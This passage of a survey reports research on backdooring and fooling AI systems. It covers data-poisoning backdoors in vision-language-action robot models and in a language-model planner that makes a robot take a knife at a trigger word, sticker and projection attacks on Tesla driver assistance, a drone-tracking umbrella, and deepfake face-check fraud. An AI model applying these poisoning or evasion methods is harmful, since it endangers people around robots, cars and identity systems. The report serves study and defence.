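The fraction α is the poisoning rate. A large network can usually make both losses small because it can use the trigger to choose between two rules. None of the clean examples contains the trigger, so they do little to correct the hidden rule, and a low poisoning rate may be enough.

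An ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor for a similar reason. Suppose a model gives the right answer for 90% of normal images and for none of the images that contain the trigger. If a fraction *q* of the test images contain the trigger, the measured accuracy is 90% × (1 − *q*). If the developer doesn't know the trigger, the test images almost certainly don't contain it, so *q* = 0 and the measured accuracy is 90%. Even if one test image in a thousand contained the trigger, the measured accuracy would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

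*BadNets* (2017) demonstrated data poisoning on a network that finds American road signs and sorts them into stop, speed limit and warning signs. The researchers trained three poisoned versions to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a small sticker on it. Each version was triggered by a different sticker.

| Network | Accuracy on normal signs, average | Accuracy on normal speed limit signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limit signs |
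|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Poisoned, first sticker | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Poisoned, second sticker | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Poisoned, third sticker | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A developer who looked only at the average would see a drop of at most three points. The drop is larger on speed limit signs, so testing each type of sign separately might raise doubts about the second network, but it would not show that a sticker was the cause.

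The researchers also put a sticky note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used only one photograph and did not involve a car. They also found a few groups of neurons in the poisoned networks that became active only when the trigger was present, which suggests that the networks had learned to detect the trigger as another kind of object.

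The 2017 method works less well on models that take both pictures and text. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested 12 attacks on two open vision-language models, with a poisoning rate of about 1%. In attacks meant to make the model refuse to answer whenever the trigger appeared, text triggers succeeded at least 99.9% of the time. A small 2017-style image trigger worked 0% of the time on one model and 5% on the other, although another kind of image trigger reached 97% and 64%. When an attack combined text and image triggers, the text usually dominated. These results matter for robots because developers often build VLAs on vision-language models.

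### From wrong labels to chosen movements

A robot outputs a long series of movements, so an attacker can aim for more than a wrong label. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated backdoors on a physical robot arm, in which an object in view changed what the arm did. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared published attacks on vision-language-action models and found that they mostly made the robot fail its task or freeze. The paper also introduced a backdoor that makes the robot carry out a complete task of the attacker's choice, such as picking up a piece of fried chicken and putting it in a rubbish bin.

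Disrupting a robot is much easier than steering it. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier backdoor on one group of simulated tasks, where it made the robot fail the user's task 94.2% of the time but complete the attacker's task only 35.6% of the time. In another group, the robot nearly always moved towards the attacker's object but often failed later, for example between lifting the object and releasing it. The poisoned model has to keep choosing the attacker's movements as the camera view changes, and a few poisoned recordings may not cover all those views.

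Huang and colleagues designed a stronger backdoor for this purpose in November 2026. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, January 2026) describes a different attack, meant only to make the robot fail. The starting position of the arm's joints triggers it, so the camera plays no part. The table compares the results on real arms.

| Study | Attacker's goal | Trigger | Poisoning rate | Goal reached with the trigger | Normal tasks completed without it | Real trials |
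|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Chosen task | Object and phrase | 4% | 50% | 60% | 200, not divided by attack |
| Guo and colleagues | Failure | Starting position | 10% | 94% | 89% (91% with clean models) | 100 per task, five tasks |
| Huang and colleagues | Chosen task | Object | About 1% | 57.5% | 60% (62.5% with a clean model) | 80 with the trigger, 80 without |

The 94% counts failures, which makes it look like by far the strongest result. By the same measure, the attack by Huang and colleagues reached 90%, because the arm failed the user's task in 72 of 80 trials. The arm also failed 40% of the time without the trigger, so the trigger accounts for only part of that 90%.

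Poisoning had little effect on normal tasks in the two studies that report a comparison. In Huang and colleagues' study, the difference was two trials in 80. Li and colleagues don't report how a clean model performed on the real arm, so it isn't clear whether poisoning contributed to their robot failing 40% of normal tasks.

### Objects and phrases as triggers

Li and colleagues compared different triggers in simulation, using three models and four groups of tasks. On average, the robot completed the attacker's sequence in 46% of trials with an object as the trigger, 67% with a phrase in the instruction and 58% with both. Without a trigger, the poisoned models completed about 75% to 77% of their normal tasks on average.

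The success rates behind these averages varied widely between tasks. On OpenVLA, the object trigger worked in 98.9% of trials in one group of tasks but only 5.3% in another, where the phrase worked every time. The tasks in the second group differ mainly in their goal, so the model may have learned to rely more on the instruction than on the scene. As in *BackdoorVLM*, adding an image trigger to a text trigger did not make the attack more successful on average.

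The 46% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can't give the robot instructions, because an object only has to be in view, while a phrase works only if somebody says or types it to the robot.

Visible triggers also seem to be less effective outside simulation. Guo and colleagues compared their backdoor, which is triggered by the robot arm's starting position, with two earlier ones triggered by objects, including the one by Wang, Pan and colleagues. In simulation, all three made the robot fail between 79% and 82% of the time on average. On the real arm, the average failure rate was 94% for the starting position and 67% and 56% for the objects. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in lighting, viewpoint and background, which alter how an object looks but not the angles of the robot's joints.

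Guo and colleagues' exact percentages deserve some caution, because a rate such as 98.3% cannot come from a single set of 100 trials. The figures may be averages of several sets. The attacker also has to put the arm into the right starting position. They imagine a maintenance technician doing this, but someone with that much access could probably sabotage the robot in simpler ways.

### Five recordings out of 500

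In one simulated test, Huang and colleagues replaced only 5 of 500 demonstrations, or recordings of correctly performed tasks. The robot then completed the attacker's task 86.4% of the time when the trigger object was present, and its normal tasks 95.2% of the time when the object was absent. The published success rate for the same model without poisoning is 97.6%. Across four models and four groups of tasks, the attack succeeded 78.2% of the time on average, and success on normal tasks fell by 3.8 percentage points.

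For the real arm, Huang and colleagues added two poisoned demonstrations to the 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. The arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials, with rates from 40% to 70% across the tasks. With so few trials, the true overall rate could plausibly be between about 47% and 68%.

However, the attacker in this study did more than supply recordings. They knew the model's internals, used them to adjust the trigger object, and controlled the training, which treated clean and poisoned examples differently. The researchers varied these advantages in the simulated test with five poisoned recordings:

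| Method | Attacker's task completed | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier methods, fixed trigger and ordinary mixed training | 7.6% and 14.8% | 86.2% and 91.6% |
| Fixed trigger, special training | 20.4% | 95.2% |
| Adjusted trigger, a single shared training update | 68.8% | 89.2% |
| Adjusted trigger, special training | 86.4% | 95.2% |

An outsider who could only add five recordings to someone else's dataset would probably get about the same results as the earlier methods. They might do much better if they could adjust the trigger on a copy of the model, which is possible when the model is free to download.

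The special training helped because the model's updates from clean and poisoned examples often conflicted in ordinary training. Huang and colleagues found such conflicts in 68% of the comparisons they made. The hidden rule is harder to learn here than with a road sign, perhaps because the clean and poisoned recordings share the same instruction and most of the scene, and differ only in the movements and one object.

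A higher poisoning rate doesn't always make the attack stronger. When Li and colleagues raised the rate from 2% to 4% and then 10%, the attack's average success rate on OpenVLA rose from 61% to 75% and then 76%. On another model, π0-fast, it rose from 28% to 43%, then fell to 41%. When Huang and colleagues adapted the same attack to their own tasks at a 1% poisoning rate, it succeeded only 10.6% of the time on OpenVLA. The different tasks and training may explain some of that drop, so the poisoning rate alone is a poor basis for comparing studies.

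### The Binghamton robot and its trigger word

In a demonstration by researchers at Binghamton University, a robot told to serve an apple picked up a toy knife and cut at a toy hand. They presented the work at IROS 2026, a robotics conference. The robot used a camera to find objects, but a word in the instruction triggered the attack, not anything the camera saw.

Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, attacked the robot's planner, a language model that turns a request into a list of steps such as "find the knife". Companies often keep one large model on a server and adapt it to each robot's job with a small set of extra parameters. The attack changes only these parameters, so inspecting the large model would not reveal it. The attacker must either supply the data for this adaptation or have access to the training.

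The researchers tested seven language models, mostly with a poisoning rate of 10%. With the trigger word, the models produced the harmful steps 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without it, they behaved safely at least 99.4% of the time. These figures are for written plans. The robot run was a demonstration without a success rate, so it shows that a real arm can carry out such a plan but not how reliably.

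The poisoned planners also performed normally on ordinary tasks, on average. In simulation, 70.7% of the poisoned Llama-2 model's plans succeeded, compared with 68.8% of the clean model's. But the success rate fell from 96.9% to 61.5% on one task and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% on another. Retraining can shift results on individual tasks even without an attack, so a developer who noticed these changes would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

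The backdoor works only if someone gives the robot the trigger word, and a person who can do that could also ask for something harmful directly. It is most useful to an attacker when the planner would refuse a direct request, or when the attacker can add the trigger word to someone else's instruction. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports that the team also designed a check that may catch harmful plans before the robot acts.

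### How an attacker's data could get in

All these experiments begin with the bad data already in place. A contractor who trains a model for someone else, or a stranger who offers one for download, can add such data freely. *BadNets* described both routes in 2017. Training was expensive, so developers outsourced it or started from a model in a public collection, and in either case the attacker could change the training method as well as the data. The strongest result by Huang and colleagues requires this kind of control.

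Developers usually retrain a downloaded model on their own data, but this may not remove a backdoor. In the simulated test by Huang and colleagues, 1,000 further training steps on clean demonstrations reduced the attack's success rate from 86.4% to 77.4%, and 5,000 steps reduced it to 73.4%. Success on normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2% after 5,000 steps, so the attack may have weakened only because the robot became worse at everything.

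Attackers could also poison a shared dataset. Robot demonstrations are expensive to record, so laboratories pool them. OpenVLA's developers trained it on about 970,000 demonstrations, and one percent of that would be 9,700, far more than a small contributor could supply unnoticed. But adapting a model to a particular job takes far fewer recordings. Guo and colleagues used 100 per task, so their 10% poisoning rate meant about ten recordings. Huang and colleagues used 200, and one percent of that is two. A contractor who records demonstrations for one factory could easily supply that many, and might well supply the whole set.

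Small datasets are also easier to check. If each recording lasts 30 seconds, as in the study by Guo and colleagues, a person could watch 500 of them in just over four hours, while 970,000 would take about 8,000 hours. In the attack by Huang and colleagues, the arm moves a different object from the one named in the instruction. An attentive viewer should notice this, but might take it for an ordinary recording mistake.

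### Poisoned web images

An attacker can poison training data through web images without any relationship with the developer. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses. Everyone who uses such a list downloads the images again, perhaps years after its creators checked them. Some of the domain names have expired by then, and whoever buys them can choose what later users receive. The researchers calculated that someone could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two well-known datasets for about $60.

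In a dataset of 400 million images, 0.01% is 40,000 images. This is strong evidence that an outsider can get images into training data, but much weaker evidence about robots, because a web image comes with a caption at most, and the backdoors that steer a robot arm depend on recorded movements. A poisoned image might teach the vision part of a robot's model to mistake one object for another, but that error would have to persist through later training on robot demonstrations. None of the robot studies described here started from poisoned web images.

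### A fixed number or a fixed share?

The danger from web data also depends on whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the examples or only a certain number. *BackdoorVLM* used a poisoning rate of about 1% in its image experiments, a hundred times the share that Carlini and colleagues could have bought. If only the number matters, their 40,000 images may be far more than enough.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The main backdoor made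 a model produce meaningless text after a trigger phrase.

A robot backdoor may not follow the same pattern. Producing nonsense is closer to making a robot fail than to steering it through a chosen task. The trigger was also text, which has been the easier kind to plant in models that combine text and images. The number of poisoned examples needed might also grow with the variety of a robot's work. Li and colleagues had their lowest success rate, an average of 28% with both triggers, on a group of long and varied tasks, and they think the poisoned recordings could not cover all the variations.

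The robot experiments varied the poisoning rate without independently varying the amount of clean data, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations. A direct test would add the same five poisoned demonstrations to sets of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 clean ones, use ordinary training that the attacker doesn't control, and measure how often a real robot arm completes the attacker's task.

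## Tests on cars and drones sold to the public

Outsiders can buy or rent a car, change something in front of its camera and watch what it does, even though they can rarely add data to the carmaker's training set or see inside the finished model. The first such tests involved driver-assistance systems, which steer, brake or hold a speed while a human driver supervises.

### The early demonstrations

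Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S. Stickers on the road made Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, steer into the lane for oncoming traffic. An image on a television in front of the windscreen made the automatic wipers start. (The lab also steered the car with a gamepad, but for that it had first broken into the car's software.)

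According to Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course*, the lab found that lane recognition coped well with broken or partly covered lines, presumably because Tesla had trained it on many imperfect roads. The lab then misled it with three small stickers. A system that accepts weak evidence of a lane may still detect one when its lines are obscured, but it may also be easy to fool with a false line.

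Tesla replied that the lane test was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can take over at any time with the steering wheel or brakes. The work did not qualify for a bug bounty, a reward for reporting flaws, although InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* quotes Tesla's praise for the effort and skill behind it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called it "solid work", the South China Morning Post reported. Tesla's argument has some force, but only when the car has an attentive driver. Keen Lab's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, so the test shows that the error can happen but not how often.

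McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work by the security firm, which ended with tests on two 2016 Teslas. Their cameras came from Mobileye, a large supplier of driver-assistance systems. The team began by altering a speed limit sign with stickers designed to fool its own classifier, then used fewer and fewer of them until one short piece of black tape made the camera read 35 mph as 85 mph.

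The researchers chose speed limits because cars at the time did not brake automatically for stop signs, but the Tesla's cruise control could adopt the speed on a sign. When the driver engaged cruise control, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) overstates the result a little, because the testers braked well before the car reached that speed. The failure may also have little to do with calculated perturbations, since an old camera may have confused two similar digits.

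McAfee also tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera. The tape did not seem to fool it, but McAfee calls this test very limited. Neither company announced plans to fix the older system. Mobileye told McAfee that newer versions handled such cases. It replied publicly that automated driving would not rely on cameras alone (Fortune, 2020). In the same article, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, called the problem a broader weakness of the systems behind self-driving cars.

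In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected a picture of a person onto the road ahead of a Tesla Model X, and Autopilot braked from 18 mph to 14. They called such projected images phantoms. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* adds that projected lane lines led the car towards oncoming traffic. The Mobileye 630, which warns the driver but cannot brake, reported a projected road sign as real.

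*Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021), a short paper by the same group, describes a test on a campus road that used a television as a digital billboard. A stop sign appeared in the corner of an advertisement for half a second, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. Nassi and colleagues report on their project page that an eighth of a second was enough.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should not have detected a solid person where there was only light. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car acts on what the camera detects even when no other sensor confirms it. That explanation fits the projected person better than the billboard. A screen is flat and solid, like a real sign, so a distance sensor could not have shown that the sign was false.

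Mobileye executives insisted on a call with a reporter for Ars Technica's *Signs from above* that their system had no flaw, since it had detected an image of a street sign and accepted it. Tesla declined to comment because some of the tests used an experimental stop-sign feature that required changing the car's internal configuration. The researchers told Threatpost that the braking and lane tests had not depended on that feature, and they left the stop-sign test out of that version of their paper.

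### Thirty combinations on four cars

An attack can be demonstrated with a single success, and the audience rarely learns how often it would have failed on other cars or with other stickers. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 security conference NDSS, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured how often such attacks fail. Wang also led the 2023 simulation in which published stop-sign attacks never made the car run the sign until the team redesigned them.

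The researchers borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not name the four, but they list five models that include them: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They tried three published methods of hiding a sign, including the detector version of the 2018 stop-sign attack. Because they could not see inside the cars' software, they developed each attack on two public detectors and relied on it transferring to the cars.

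Each sign had six altered versions. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs (one car does both), which made five pairings of car and sign, or 30 combinations with the altered versions. For each combination, someone drove the car past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. The attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

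| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| From 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| From 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| From 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run. In the other two, which involved the same car, the attack hid the stop sign in all three runs. The 2022 method failed in every run, although its designers had reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

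The low average suggests that a sticker on a sign is unlikely to fool whatever car comes along, but an attacker targeting a particular model could do better. The researchers tried only six versions of the stop sign on that car, and two worked every time. An attacker could run the same tests on a rented car. The original success rates would have been a poor guide to choosing a version, because the least transferable method worked and the most transferable one did not.

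Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally, since a car that missed the sign on half of all approaches would still have a one in eight chance of recognising it three times in a row. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they count every car sold by the five brands on their list, including one brand they did not test. They scored the dashboard display while a person drove, so the two successful attacks do not show a car running a stop sign.

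### Sign memory

Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the failures is a design they call spatial memorization. Unlike an ordinary tracker, a system with this design remembers a sign and its position, once it has recognised the sign, until the car has driven past, however long that takes.

To test for this, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, and hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds before driving past where it had been. Three of the four cars responded in every trial as if the sign were still there, even after a full minute. A speed limit appeared on the dashboard when the car passed the empty spot, while a stop sign stayed on the display until the car passed that spot.

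With such a memory, an attack that hides a sign has to succeed every time the car has an opportunity to recognise it. An attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. If each attack succeeds with probability *p* at each of *n* independent opportunities, then

chance of hiding a real sign = *p*ⁿ,

chance of making a false sign register = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a car has 20 opportunities to detect a sign as it approaches, an attack that works 90% of the time at each one hides the sign for the whole approach only 12% of the time. To hide the sign on four approaches out of five, the attack would have to work about 99% of the time at each opportunity. A false sign that the car accepts 5% of the time at each opportunity registers at least once on 64% of approaches.

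Real frames are not independent. If all 20 opportunities always had the same outcome, the chances would be 90% for hiding and 5% for the false sign. Actual drives probably fall between these figures and the formulas' results, so the formulas underestimate the chance of hiding and overestimate the chance of a false sign.

Wang and colleagues used a version of these formulas to rescore the three hiding attacks, this time on public detectors. They filmed printed signs outdoors at up to 30 m and assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph. In the first three rows of the table, the attacker knows the detector. The last row averages all three attacks over six detectors that the attacker does not know.

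| Hiding attack | Average success over all distances | Estimated success against a car with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| From 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| From 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| From 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, on unknown detectors | 39.1% | 12.6% |

The 2018 attack succeeded in every frame between 25 and 30 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, where a car with sign memory would almost certainly recognise the sign. The last row also helps to explain the gap between 51.6% and 6.67%. The first figure is mostly measured per frame and the second per drive, so they would differ even if the commercial systems were no better than the public ones.

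Sign memory doesn't explain which cars resisted the attacks, though, since the only car without it was never fooled and one of the three with it was. Perhaps the car without sign memory had a better detector, or one less like the public detectors used to develop the attacks. The study covered only four cars, and the researchers had no access to their software, so it can't establish the reason.

The slow speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. If one second is enough to recognise a sign, the slower car has several times as many chances to do so, and a hiding attack that failed on the roof might work better on a road.

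The same reasoning suggests that false signs deserve more attention. The 2019 paper proposed both a hiding attack and a false-sign attack. When Wang and colleagues averaged over frames on a known detector, the hiding attack looked about three times as effective as the false sign. When they accounted for sign memory, the false sign did better, with an estimated success rate of 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. On unknown detectors, the estimates were 64.2% for the false sign and 12.4% for hiding.

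Sign memory may also make it pointless to refine false signs. One published refinement added 22 percentage points to the share of frames in which a false sign fooled the detector, but raised the estimated success rate against a car with sign memory only from 98.2% to 100%.

The researchers calculated these results and did not show any of the four cars a false sign. The closest evidence from a real product comes from the phantom tests, in which a Tesla stopped for a stop sign that was visible for a fraction of a second. This fits the prediction, but the tests involved one older model, and it isn't known whether that car had sign memory.

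### A drone that follows a box

Many consumer drones can follow a person automatically and film them from a steady distance. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025; NDSS 2026), from the same university group, describes an attack on this function. The person being followed opens a printed umbrella and points it at the drone, and the drone flies closer.

The drone's tracker draws a box around the person in each frame. In the most common design, the drone has no direct measurement of the distance and relies on the size of the box. As with the road signs, size in the image shrinks with distance: a person of height *s* at distance *d* appears with height *fs*/*d*, where *f* is the focal length. The drone stores the height of the box at the start, when the distance is *d*₀, and then moves forwards or backwards to keep it the same. Suppose the tracker reports a box with only a fraction *r* of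 the correct height. The drone moves forward until the reported height matches the stored one, so that

*r* × *fs*/*d* = *fs*/*d*₀, which gives *d* = *rd*₀.

A box reported at half its true height therefore reduces a gap of 10 m to 5 m. At 5 m the box has the expected size again, so the controller detects no error, as with the constant false offset in the lane-keeping example. The full formula also accounts for the difference in size between the umbrella and the person.

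The error can also grow as the drone approaches. The camera records the umbrella in more detail at close range, and Xie and colleagues designed some patterns to make the tracker lock onto a smaller and smaller part of them as the distance shrinks. If *r* fell from 0.5 to 0.3 by the time the drone reached 5 m, the drone would continue to 3 m.

### From a known tracker to drones from a shop

Xie and colleagues first tested the umbrellas on a drone they had built, using four trackers whose internals they knew. For safety, someone carried the drone along the ground towards the umbrella instead of flying it. The tests started from seven distances between 6 and 12 m, and each continued until the tracker's box reached its original size.

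All six patterns brought the drone within 9 m, roughly the range of a net gun, in every trial, but some trials started closer than that. Only the two patterns designed to work better at close range brought it within half a metre, close enough to hit, and they did so every time.

The researchers then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without any knowledge of the drones' software. The two lighter models follow at about 2 m by default, so the thresholds of 9 m and 6 m don't apply to them.

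| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m or crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 80% |

In a separate demonstration, the attacker caught the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun after it came closer. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones rushed to catch up with a person who seemed to be moving away because they lack some of the checks in the Mini 4 Pro's tracking software. The lighter drones' short starting distance must also have made a collision easier.

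Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten repeated tests, and neither did a printed one with similar colours, so the drones were responding to the pattern. The successful pattern was not one of the two that had brought the home-built drone within half a metre. The 100% and 60% to 80% figures come from tests with different patterns, starting distances and kinds of movement, so the difference between them does not measure how much less effective an attack is when the attacker can't see the tracker's internals.

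The commercial results are better evidence of the danger to real products because those drones flew themselves. But with only ten flights, the true rate behind a 60% result could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

UC Irvine (2026), the researchers' university, says they told DJI and HoverAir about the weakness, but the paper reports no reply from either company. The university adds that a criminal could use the attack to escape a police drone, and a stalking victim could use it to bring down a drone that is following them. DJI's drones are the subject of a political dispute in the United States. DroneXL (2026) notes that the experiments ended before the communications regulator there put foreign-made drones on a restricted list in December 2025, so the work is hard to dismiss as a response to that decision.

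### Why a second look helped the cars and not the drones

On the cars, attacks that transferred 51.6% of the time in the original papers worked in only 6.67% of combinations. By contrast, the successful umbrella pattern averaged only 18.2% in video tests on known trackers other than the one it was made for, yet it brought down two of the commercial drones in most flights. The scores are not directly comparable, and the video score was deliberately strict, but the systems also use successive images in different ways.

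A road sign stays where it is and keeps its meaning, so a car can safely act on a sign it read ten seconds ago. One correct reading is enough, and later errors don't erase it. A drone following a person has to keep updating the box it draws around them, because they move and it would soon lose them if it relied on an old measurement. A correct box in one frame gives little protection if the next one is wrong.

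A car drives towards the sign whether or not the attack is working, and usually gets a clearer view of it on the way. The drone approaches because the attack is working, which gives it a clearer view of the attacker's pattern. The attacker can also keep turning the umbrella towards the drone, while a sticker on a sign has to work from whatever angle the car approaches.

Because the drone has no memory, its error is easier to reverse than a car's, unless the drone has already hit something or been caught in a net. If the attacker closed the umbrella and the tracker found the whole person again, the box would suddenly be too large and the drone should back away to its original distance. A car that had detected a false stop sign might keep it in memory until it had passed the spot, even if the image disappeared immediately.

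## Recorded incidents outside the laboratory

After a real attack, investigators have to work out what the attacker changed from whatever evidence remains, whereas the researchers who tested cars and drones already knew. Several public collections try to track AI incidents. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works with the US government, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, and the OECD, an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor.

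Most documented cases of people deceiving a camera-based system for gain involve face checks at banks and government offices, not cars or robots. A face check is a very simple agent, but its result can open an account or release a payment without anyone looking at the image.

### The Shanghai invoice fraud

Prosecutors in Shanghai charged a group with issuing false tax invoices through shell companies. To register a company on a government platform, the group had to pass a check of the registered person's face. According to Lan Tianming (2021) in the *Xinhua Daily Telegraph*, members bought other people's photographs and identity details for 30 yuan each, less than $5, and turned the photographs into short videos in which the faces nodded and blinked. These movements are meant to satisfy liveness detection, a test of whether a real person is in front of the camera. During the check, a modified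 phone sent the platform the prepared video without starting its camera.

The attackers spoofed the sensor by replacing its output, which is much easier on a phone they own than in someone else's car.

The platform accepted the faces, and the group registered its companies. The group also got past the face check in an app for electronic business licences, which let its members use the licences as if they were company clerks. It isn't clear whether an official also reviewed the registrations. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors charged two people, who had operated since 2018. The Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News* (2021) reported that the people who defeated the face checks were later held criminally liable for misusing personal data.

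Prosecutors put the total value of the invoices at more than 500 million yuan, about $76 million. MITRE (2023) describes "losses of over $77 million", and according to AVID (2023), another database, the pair collected that sum. Both claims seem to confuse the value of the invoices with the money lost or collected. Companies typically buy false invoices to claim expenses they never had. The actual loss isn't public, but if buyers had used every invoice this way, at a tax rate of 25%, the lost tax would have been about 125 million yuan, or $19 million.

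AVID also classifies the case as an adversarial example, which is misleading. The video showed the face of the person whose identity the group was using, so a more accurate recognition network would have accepted it too. The attack worked because the platform assumed that the video came from a camera.

### More false faces

In June 2026, police in Jiaozhou, in eastern China, broke up a group that fed synthetic videos to the identity checks of social media and video apps. The group allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026). The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) describes a network in Qingdao that had made more than 50,000 face videos by March. Jiaozhou is part of Qingdao, so the groups may be connected,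 and the two figures may cover some of the same activity.

In Vietnam, a bank transfer of 10 million dong (roughly $400) or more requires a face scan, so an attacker who can fake a face can move money directly. Biometric Update reports that a money-laundering group paid local people to open accounts and supply 30-second videos of their faces, then used AI-generated versions of the faces to make transfers without the account holders. Police froze about 1,000 accounts. In a separate case, the OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam* (2026) reports that a group manipulated phone cameras to access more than 1,000 accounts. An AI system wrote that summary, as it did the Qingdao one, so its description of the method may be unreliable.

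Other fraudsters change what is in front of the camera instead of tampering with the camera itself. NDTV reports that a gang in the Indian state of Gujarat allegedly played generated videos on a screen during identity checks, then changed the phone numbers linked to victims' identity records and opened bank accounts. In an even simpler case, reported in Finextra's *Cops arrest man for taping photos to a dummy*, Brazilian police arrested a man who allegedly used dummies with photos taped to them to pass banks' face checks and take out loans.

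These reports rarely include failed attempts, but The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program* does. The Hong Kong group opened 54 bank accounts with stolen identity cards and made up to 90 loan applications. Lenders granted four, or about 4%, though they may have refused many of the others for reasons unrelated to the applicant's face. A report that mentioned only the four loans would have made the method look far more reliable.

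In Spain, a man allegedly made 38 attempts to get digital certificates in the names of 30 people, using face-changing software during live video checks. Some checks also involve a person, and it is unclear from SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) whether an employee or a program made the decisions in this case. According to the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), the risk is greatest where identity checks are fully automated or unsupervised.

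### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In the clearest public case of outsiders controlling what driverless cars do, protesters immobilised them with only traffic cones. In July 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began placing cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise taxis to protest against their expansion. *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, an NPR report published by KQED, describes two activists doing this to an empty car. Its side lights began to flash orange, and it stayed where it was. The cars generally did not move until someone removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times over a few months.

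The group also published its method in a demonstration video on TikTok, which Taylor (2023) mentions in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*. A Mission Local reporter accompanied four members one Saturday evening. They met at about 9:30 p.m. and reached their third and last car at 10:40.

The perception model may have made no mistake, since there was an object on the car, and stopping may have been what the planner was supposed to do. A car can't easily distinguish a protest from an accident that has left something on its bonnet. By the measures used in laboratory studies, the attack would count as a success against the whole system but not against any of its components.

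Waymo and Cruise did not answer NPR's questions about why a cone could disable their cars, so it isn't known whether the software recognised the cone, detected a partly blocked sensor, or followed a more general rule. Ziwen Wan, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, whose own research used open-source driving software, told NPR that developers program such cars to be overly cautious because a safety violation would be very serious. That caution lets anyone with a cone stop a car, and the protesters relied on the car responding predictably.

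Stopping is usually less dangerous than driving on, but a car stopped in the middle of a street can still cause harm. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue operations. In some, the cars blocked firehouse driveways or did not move for first responders.

### A patterned car at Def Con

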